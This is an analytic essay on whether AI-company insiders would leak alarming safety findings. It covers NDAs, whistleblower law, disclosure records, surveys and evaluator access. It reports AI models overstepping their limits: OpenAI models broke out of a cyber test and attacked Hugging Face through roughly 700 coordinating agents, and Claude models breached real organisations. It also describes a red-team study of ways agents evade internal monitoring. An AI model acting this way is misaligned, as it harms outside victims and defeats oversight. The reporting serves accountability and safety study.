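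The group's most specific allegation concerned a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Platformer called this the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the New York Times article. Kokotajlo had given up a fortune to speak, but he had no documents to show, so readers had only his second-hand account and Microsoft's denial to go on.

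### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws, and followed it with a letter to the agency's chair dated 1 July 2024. The complaint became public that month. Associated Press (2024) reported that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted employees from speaking to regulators about the risks of its technology.

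In their letter, published in Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024), the whistleblowers went beyond the equity threat. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments the SEC offers successful whistleblowers. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

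The complaint also reached Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime supporter of whistleblower laws. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to government regulators. The SEC does not normally confirm or deny investigations, so its silence after a complaint is weak evidence of whether it has acted.

The complaint did not claim that any model was dangerous. The whistleblowers filed it with the SEC, a financial regulator, because the SEC had a specific rule about agreements that silence people, and no federal agency had an equivalent rule for AI safety.

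### What a contract can lawfully forbid

An employee who breaks a valid non-disclosure agreement may have to pay damages. American law limits these agreements, and three limits matter most for AI companies in California.

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies, such as OpenAI in 2024. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

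An alarming finding isn't in itself a securities violation, but it could be relevant to one if the company told investors that its monitoring worked while managers knew that a model had evaded it. The employee in the test case could be confident that the rule applied only if they connected the logs to such a misleading statement.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee they failed to notify. The immunity applies to trade secret claims, and its text does not mention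 ordinary claims for breach of contract. It also does not protect someone who gives the secret to a newspaper.

California goes further for information about unlawful acts in the workplace. Under the Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, an employer may not use an employment or separation agreement to stop people from disclosing such acts, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement must state this exception. The law doesn't limit who may receive the information, so it can cover a disclosure to the press. But it expressly lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

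| Law | Whom an insider may tell | What the information must concern | Does it protect giving the test-case logs to a newspaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible securities violation | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A government official or lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of any law | No |
| Silenced No More Act | Anyone | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Only if the logs reveal unlawful conduct, and perhaps not even then |

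The last answer is uncertain because the legislature wrote the Act mainly to address harassment and discrimination, and a court might not treat a company's handling of a deceptive model as an unlawful act "in the workplace." All three laws also require some suspected illegality, the weakness that the signatories of the 2024 letter had identified. If a company shelves a frightening result without breaking any law, it can usually forbid its employees to publish the result.

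### Why a doubtful clause can still keep people quiet

OpenAI's exit agreement may never have been enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and Vox found that OpenAI had offered departing employees only equity they had already earned. A former employee who had signed the agreement and later worked with METR wrote in a comment on the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that recent legal advice suggested the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up.

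This person had assumed when signing that the clause couldn't forbid true and reasonable criticism, and had never considered that OpenAI might take back the equity. The clause probably had little effect on someone who read it that way. Others read it literally and had good reasons to be careful, even if they suspected a court would side with them.

A former employee with $1.7 million in equity might think the company has only a 10 percent chance of enforcing the clause. Criticising the company would still mean an expected loss of $170,000, not counting any legal fees.

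OpenAI could also act against a critic without winning in court, because it decided who could take part in its tender offers and could leave the critic out. The former employee would then have to sue to get access to the money, whereas in an ordinary breach-of-contract claim the company has to sue and prove its case.

OpenAI's seven-day deadline added to the pressure to sign. It would normally have satisfied California's rule that employers give people at least five business days to consider a separation agreement, but a week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands both employment law and private-company equity. Signing was the safe choice for someone who could not get advice in time.

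Secrecy about the agreement itself made matters worse, because former colleagues could not openly compare their terms, share a lawyer's opinion or find out who else had refused to sign. Keeping them apart in this way can silence people who might have acted together. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, warned that companies use non-disclosure agreements to stop workers from sharing information with one another as well as with the public.

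The SEC has recognised that a clause can do harm even if no one enforces it. In its first case under Rule 21F-17, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting, but it acted because the wording could discourage people from doing so.

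### What happened when states narrowed these agreements

Changes in state law offer a better test of how much such agreements silence people, because the OpenAI case can't show how much more people would have said without them. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. They compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, changed after the laws took effect with how they changed where the law stayed the same.

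Average employer ratings fell by about 5 percent, which would take a company from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. Reviews contained more negative information, and workers made more complaints to federal agencies. Reviewers also became less likely to hide parts of their identity, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

These are averages over whole workforces, including many people who had nothing bad to report or had never signed a restrictive agreement. The effect on people who had signed one and had something bad to report could be much larger. However, the states passed their laws after the #MeToo movement, when workers may have become more willing to complain for other reasons. The final version of the study, *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), relates the change in reviews to how widely employers used the agreements,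 which makes a general change in attitudes a less likely explanation.

A second study, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025), is more relevant to leaks because it measured press coverage. It found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements that covered misconduct, news coverage of the affected firms increased relative to other firms. The extra articles were mainly about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and overall coverage became more negative. The increase was concentrated in firms with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier AI companies have the visibility, but very few people may know about an alarming finding.

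Both studies suggest that silencing agreements hold back real information, and that people share it more willingly when the law clearly permits it. Courts were often reluctant to enforce contracts that concealed crimes even before these laws, so part of the change may have come from telling workers plainly that they could speak. But posting a Glassdoor review takes little effort or risk and requires no documents. The laws also covered only unlawful conduct, so the results are weaker evidence of how an engineer would treat a dangerous but legal secret.

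### How long the secrets lasted

By Kwon's account, the equity provision had existed since 2019, so it stayed out of the news for about five years. Everyone who left OpenAI and read the exit papers could have revealed it. It began to come out when Kokotajlo, who had not signed, said publicly what his refusal might cost him. Former employees then gave Vox documents, and somebody leaked Kwon's internal message within days. This looks much more like people encouraging one another than like leakers acting independently, as the simple formula assumes.

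The security incident that worried Aschenbrenner is a second example from the same company. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting, citing two people who spoke anonymously.

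Grimes's method of working backwards from exposed secrets can give a rough leak rate for this case. If, for illustration, 300 employees knew about the breach, they kept it quiet for 375 person-years. If the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time it came out, the yearly rate would be about 0.18 percent per person. At that rate, a secret known to 200 people would have about a 17 percent chance of leaking within half a year. Like Grimes's rates, this estimate is based on a secret that came out. Staff may have agreed with the executives that the breach was not a serious public danger, in which case an alarming finding would leak faster.

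An exit contract is also unusually easy to leak. Every departing employee receives a copy, the signatures help prove it is genuine, and a reporter needs no technical training to see why it matters. The employee in the test case, by contrast, has logs that few journalists could interpret. Only a handful of colleagues may have opened them, so managers would have a short list of suspects.

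## What insiders disclosed in 2025 and 2026

After the OpenAI dispute, insiders at AI companies kept giving reporters internal information, usually anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit Karl Koch founded, has collected and summarised many of these disclosures. Its collection can be used to check whether anyone has yet leaked the kind of finding that *AI 2027* describes.

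### How AIWI chose its cases

AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70, according to its *Case Studies*. It then focused on cases that concerned AI safety risks or frontier AI companies, and had published 22 of them by March 2026. Six of the 22 have a named whistleblower, and the other 16 rely on anonymous sources.

In a separate count, AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Its *Anonymous Sources* classes 16 of them as related to AI safety, a broad category that includes delays to a data-centre project and the departure of half of a company's founders.

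AIWI used public material such as news articles, company documents and congressional records. It asked the named whistleblowers to check their own entries, though not all replied, and it did not contact the companies. The summaries therefore lean towards the insiders' side. They also leave out any disclosure that no journalist chose to publish.

The six named cases on AIWI's list go back to 2018. Five are Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft. The sixth covers Daniel Kokotajlo and the "right to warn" letter. According to AIWI, four of the six raised their concerns internally before going outside. Most were worried about products already in use, including Tesla's Autopilot and a Microsoft image generator that produced violent pictures. AIWI describes only Kokotajlo's case as being about existential risk.

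AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts extra public scrutiny as an effect. It also picked well-known cases, so its collection is unlikely to include an insider whom everybody ignored. AIWI credits only two of the cases with a significant influence on new laws. It links the 2024 letter to California's SB 53, and Haugen's disclosures to European and British rules for online platforms.

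### What the 16 anonymous cases revealed

Some of the cases could go in more than one row of this table, which sorts them by the main thing the public learned.

| What came out | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Business troubles and contracts | 3 | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; xAI's unusual route to a $200 million Pentagon contract; the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop limits on military use |
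| Staffing | 2 | OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team; the exit of half of xAI's founders |
| Conduct | 5 | Allegations that Sam Altman misled OpenAI's board; OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics; its tool for tracing leaks; its reluctance to publish research on job losses; US officials' use of xAI's Grok to monitor federal workers |
| Policy documents | 1 | Meta's rules for what its chatbots could say to children |
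| Tests and model behaviour | 5 | OpenAI's shorter safety tests; Meta's benchmark scores for Llama 4; changes to Grok's instructions; requests to Grok for child sexual abuse material; staff warnings about Grok's sexual images |

None of the 16, as AIWI summarises them, was an internal finding that a model was misaligned or escaping control.

A few disclosures resembled leaks of alarming safety findings in some respects. Anonymous Meta engineers revealed that the company's largest Llama 4 model was not ready, and that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to public benchmarks. They leaked internal test information, but it showed that a model was weaker than it looked, not that it was unsafe. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were already public, and insiders explained how the chatbot's instructions had produced them.

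The warnings about Grok's sexual images look most like the test case, because staff raised an alarm, managers carried on, and documents reached a newspaper. More than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI spoke to the Washington Post and disclosed internal documents. They said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' tools could be used to make sexual images of children, and that the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. But the story appeared in February 2026, after Grok's fake sexual images had become a public scandal. The harm they described is also a serious crime almost everywhere, and readers could understand it without an expert's help.

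AIWI writes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the article and counts the raid among the consequences of anonymous disclosure. Police rarely plan a raid in a few days, so the investigation was probably well under way before the article came out.

The collection also includes fewer company insiders than it seems to. Federal workers and officials supplied much of the information about Grok's use in government, xAI's Pentagon contract and the dispute with Anthropic. The nonprofits' own leaders made the OpenAI subpoenas public. That leaves about a dozen cases in which most sources seem to have come from inside an AI company. OpenAI accounts for seven of the 16 entries and xAI for six, although AIWI's summary gives six and five.

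### OpenAI's shorter tests and Meta's chatbot rules

The most informative leak about safety testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, including one who had tested its o3 model, told the newspaper that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary, testers said they had six months to evaluate an earlier model and discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. METR, which tested models for OpenAI, corroborated the account.

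These eight people leaked information about safety while the practice was still going on. They described a working condition that every tester had experienced, so nobody had to hand over a particular result, and OpenAI would have found it hard to identify any one of them among so many possible sources. The employee in the test case would have to hand over a particular result, and fewer people could be the source.

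Shorter tests also reduce the number of alarming findings that could leak. If a dangerous capability takes two months to find and the testers have a week, insiders will have no finding to reveal. A company that shortens testing only to release a model sooner could therefore also lower its risk of an embarrassing leak.

The Meta leak had a much larger effect. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document, about 200 pages long, setting out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules let chatbots engage children in romantic or "sensual" conversation. They also permitted some racist content presented as hypothetical, and false medical information if it carried a disclaimer. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. AIWI attributes the disclosure to one anonymous employee.

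Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to AI companies, a Senate investigation opened, the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry, and Meta overhauled its rules for teenage users.

In these cases, one person with a document achieved more than eight people who described a process. The document was in plain English, named departments had approved it, and the company could not say that the source had misunderstood it. The logs in the test case have none of these advantages. An internal memo like the one in *AI 2027*, in which researchers interpret the evidence in ordinary prose, falls in between. A leak of an alarming finding may therefore achieve a good deal more if researchers have already written the finding up in such a memo.

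### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read statement by any AI insider came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He included no documents, but wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

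His announcement had more than 115 million views by the following evening, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios. Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there would vest. He still held equity in OpenAI. Coxon did make a financial sacrifice, but Kokotajlo had expected to lose shares he had already earned.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him within hours and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could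 kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took the warnings seriously and thought members of Congress should know about them, but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise."

Coxon was fairly clear that he was giving a judgement. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. Similarly, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. The closest Coxon came to revealing something internal was his remark that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. This stopped being much of a secret once Hubinger and Marks had confirmed it under their own names.

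Coxon offered no finding, so readers who doubted him had nothing to examine. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, thought the AI incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Hall reports this view in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, along with Coxon's explanation that the July break-in at Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak. An authorised disclosure by OpenAI therefore contributed to a resignation at Anthropic, roughly the reverse of the usual picture, in which an insider forces a company to admit something.

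Voicing concern had also become much more common by then. In July, after the break-in, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to slow the most advanced development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two years earlier, the "right to warn" letter had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. The two letters asked for different things, and signing with a thousand others is safer than signing with 12. Still, AI researchers as a group no longer seem afraid to say that they are worried.

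The effect on Congress is harder to judge. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that, by its account, would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. The article quotes no senator who makes that connection, and other events at the time could also explain their support. A week later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing both the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts."

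Senator Bernie Sanders responded directly to Coxon the next day, agreeing with him and promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month, but it had not become law when Reason published *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* in November 2026. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law.

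Within days of the resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. On 5 October, Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that they described a reckless culture and a race to build technology that the companies don't know how to control. It also calls Congress "inactive" and notes that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and signed an agreement that left companies largely to police themselves. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to bring information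 "either on the record or confidentially."

Coxon's case weakens one objection to forecasts like *AI 2027*, that the public would ignore an insider. It gives less support to the idea that public attention would lead to government limits. Three months later, despite enormous attention, public agreement from colleagues and concessions from chief executives, there was still no binding federal limit on AI development. A leaked finding might have more effect because lawmakers could ask the company to explain it. It might also have less, since an ambiguous log is harder to understand than a sentence about human extinction.

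### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before the New York hearing, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute became public on 8 October, when the three posted a letter they had sent to the company's safety leadership. None of them had given an alarming finding to the press, and two had been working on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and for Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation that examined OpenAI's records of the incident. He wrote that OpenAI had given him no details of what was wrong with how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing.

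Balesni similarly wrote that the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any. Part of his job was to work with other companies on commitments to keep the reasoning of AI models open to monitoring, and he wrote in the letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, ABC News reported.

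Wang, whose case did not directly involve evaluators, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their letter's recommendations to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety staff. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

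Both accounts could be partly true. Wang acknowledges that she had access she no longer needed, and a company may have proper reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation. But Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI had not told even them exactly what they had done, so their colleagues can't tell which dealings with outsiders are safe.

Most of the evidence that this has had a chilling effect comes from the people who lost their jobs. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. They know the company well, but they also have a stake in the dispute. No one has published a count of concerns raised inside OpenAI before and after October. A chilling effect would also be hard to detect, because the people it silenced would not speak publicly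 about it.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead gave METR a continuing role in November, but that does little to reassure employees who are unsure how freely they may talk to METR's staff.

### What the companies announced themselves

The companies themselves disclosed the most alarming information of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an AI-driven attack had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the platform to find a solution to the test problem. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then made contact.

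Five days is much shorter than the 15 months between OpenAI telling its staff about the 2023 hack and the New York Times revealing it. But OpenAI had less choice in 2026, because its models had attacked another company, which had already publicly disclosed the breach and was investigating who had done it. The test case has no outside victim, so nobody beyond the company would be asking questions.

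OpenAI took longer to release the details. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face published its own 23-page account at the end of July, alongside a short update from OpenAI. OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement, together with reports by two independent research organisations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

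The outside report by METR and Redwood Research added that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers could publish this because OpenAI had let them examine internal records, which Korbak helped them do.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of what a company will reveal when it might have been able to keep an incident secret. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It told those organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. One model reached a live database, another published a malicious software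 package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic could perhaps have kept those two incidents quiet, but it published them within a week of finding them. The embarrassment was probably easier to accept that month than usual, because a competitor had just admitted to something similar and another leak or a victim's report might have made staying silent look much worse.

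The earliest of these incidents happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The evidence was in Anthropic's files for about three months, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone had recognised it. If nobody had, no employee could have leaked it.

Authorised disclosure also lets the company decide how to describe a problem. In July Anthropic called the three incidents more operational failures than alignment failures, because a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it published a new analysis that put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this less comfortable reading, but for about six weeks the public had only the milder one, and an employee who privately disagreed would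 have had little to leak except an opinion.

### Outside evaluators with a right to publish

Both companies then gave outsiders more access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting third-party evaluators see more, and the details came in October and November.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organisations also publish independently, but OpenAI may redact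 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow | Confidential information |
| Delays | Not among the announced powers | The company may request them |

An evaluator on these terms can tell the public about an internal problem without leaking, which an employee can't do. METR had already shown how this could work when one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring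 its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

Nobody lost their job over METR's report, and OpenAI published an account of what it had changed. A similar report from an anonymous employee would have counted as a serious safety leak.

The arrangements would help with the test case only if the evaluators found the shelved logs. At Anthropic, six people with broad access might well find them, or a worried employee might direct them to the logs. At OpenAI, the logs would also have to fall within the agreed scope, and almost anything in them could be redacted as confidential. A delay may matter as much as a redaction if the company is weeks from training its next model. Access also still depends on the company's consent. After the October dismissals, an OpenAI employee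 might hesitate to show an evaluator where to look.

### Why there is no leak rate to calculate

The record includes 16 anonymous cases, several public resignations and no leaked finding of misalignment. This doesn't show that insiders are unlikely to leak such findings, because we would also need to know how many alarming findings companies have kept quiet. Hagen's objection to Grimes applies again, since nobody can count the secrets that are still hidden.

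If companies had shelved n such findings by now, and each had the same independent chance p of having leaked, the chance that none had leaked would be (1 − p)^n.

| Hidden findings (n) | If p is 5 percent | If p is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% |

Insiders' silence would be strong evidence that leaks are unlikely if companies had hidden ten alarming findings, but almost no evidence if they had hidden one or none. ARI and its co-signatories told the Senate that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models," which suggests that they think companies have hidden at least one, but they gave no number. When a company publishes its worst findings, its staff have fewer left to leak, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements in July are not evidence that their staff would have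 stayed silent.

The count of leaks may also be incomplete, because AIWI would have no record of some disclosures. For example, an insider may have taken test logs to a reporter who could not verify them and dropped the story, or to a regulator who kept the report confidential.

It is also unclear what to count in the denominator of a leak rate. In Anthropic's April incident, the dangerous behaviour was recorded in a transcript that nobody had read. During OpenAI's unmonitored reinforcement learning runs, a model could have misbehaved without triggering an alert.

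## Surveys and experiments: what people say they would do and what they do

The record of disclosures includes only people who spoke. Surveys can reach employees who kept quiet or never had anything to report, and experiments can put many people in the same position and count how many act. None of the studies below measured how many AI company employees would leak an alarming finding. Their results bear on narrower questions, such as whether employees know where to take a concern and whether people can predict how they would act.

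### What AI employees know about reporting

AIWI's 2025 survey of staff at frontier AI companies, in which about half of respondents doubted their ability to judge a risk, also asked what they knew about reporting one. Koch gave early results on The Cognitive Revolution:

- 55 percent worked at a company that said it had a reporting policy, but they did not know that it existed or where to find it.
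- More than 90 percent could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch added that the vast majority had received no training in how to report and that some were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board.

He gave these percentages without saying how many people had answered, so 55 percent could mean 6 people out of 11 or 550 out of 1,000. The number of respondents matters most for the unanimous answer about government. If 11 employees chosen at random all lacked confidence, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of all staff who have confidence would be about 24 percent. With 100 respondents, it would be about 3 percent.

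AIWI also sent the survey through its own network before adding a public call for responses, so its sample was not random. People in touch with a whistleblowing nonprofit probably worry about their employers more than their colleagues do, so the survey may exaggerate how much staff distrust official channels. It probably also overstates how much staff know about whistleblower support. Nearly all respondents couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, even though they had just heard from one, and staff outside AIWI's network may know even less.

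Some employees seem reluctant even to ask how reporting works. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who didn't know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation." A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out who had taken training on internal reporting.

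This could make leaks more or less likely. According to Koch, some respondents thought their only option for an important concern was to go straight to a journalist. An employee who knows of no internal channel and expects nothing from government might leak sooner than a better-informed colleague, but others in the same position would probably give up. The survey covered what people knew and trusted, and the results Koch described don't include how many would go to the press.

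AIWI later developed another survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The checks should make the answers more trustworthy than those from 2025, although employees still choose whether to take part.

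The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with a wider group of AI and software engineers, working in technology, finance, chip-making and research. They readily identified inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. AIWI's respondents were less sure of their judgement, perhaps because they had stranger risks in mind, such as a model hiding something, which is harder to check for than an inaccurate output.

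### What company policies promise

When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, only OpenAI had done so. One company, which Koch would not name, sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. OpenAI updated its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, which could put pressure on other companies to follow, according to The Information. Google and Meta publish codes of conduct but keep their full whistleblowing policies internal.

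AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* compared what seven companies disclose about their reporting channels. It found that the channels vary widely in which concerns they cover, how they protect people from retaliation and how independent their reviewers are.

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' whistleblowing policies is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of their policies, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. It gave 0 where it had no information. The table compares some of these scores with the institute's scores from November 2025.

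| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protects going to the media as a last resort, 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects going to the media as a last resort, 2026 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports of suppressed safety results and similar deception, 2026 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
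| Measures how well the system works, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four companies, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 0.5 or less overall in 2026.

Overall scores rose at four of the five companies in the table, but the score for protecting employees who go to the media fell at two of them. In 2025, before Anthropic had published its policy, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it broadly protected employees who disclosed a serious concern to external parties when internal channels failed. The question included accredited journalists as an example of external parties. The 2026 score is based on the published policy, which probably contains no such promise.

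OpenAI had given the same answer as Anthropic and noted that its policy specifically protected disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. Google still scores 10, but its policy is not public, and the company told the institute in the same questionnaire that some of its agreements limit public disclosure. An employee would be unwise to treat any of these scores as permission to give test logs to a newspaper.

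In the test case, managers have shelved a safety result, so the score on suppressed safety results is the most relevant. OpenAI scores only 2 on it, although its policy covers safety concerns in general. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if the complaint led to a dispute.

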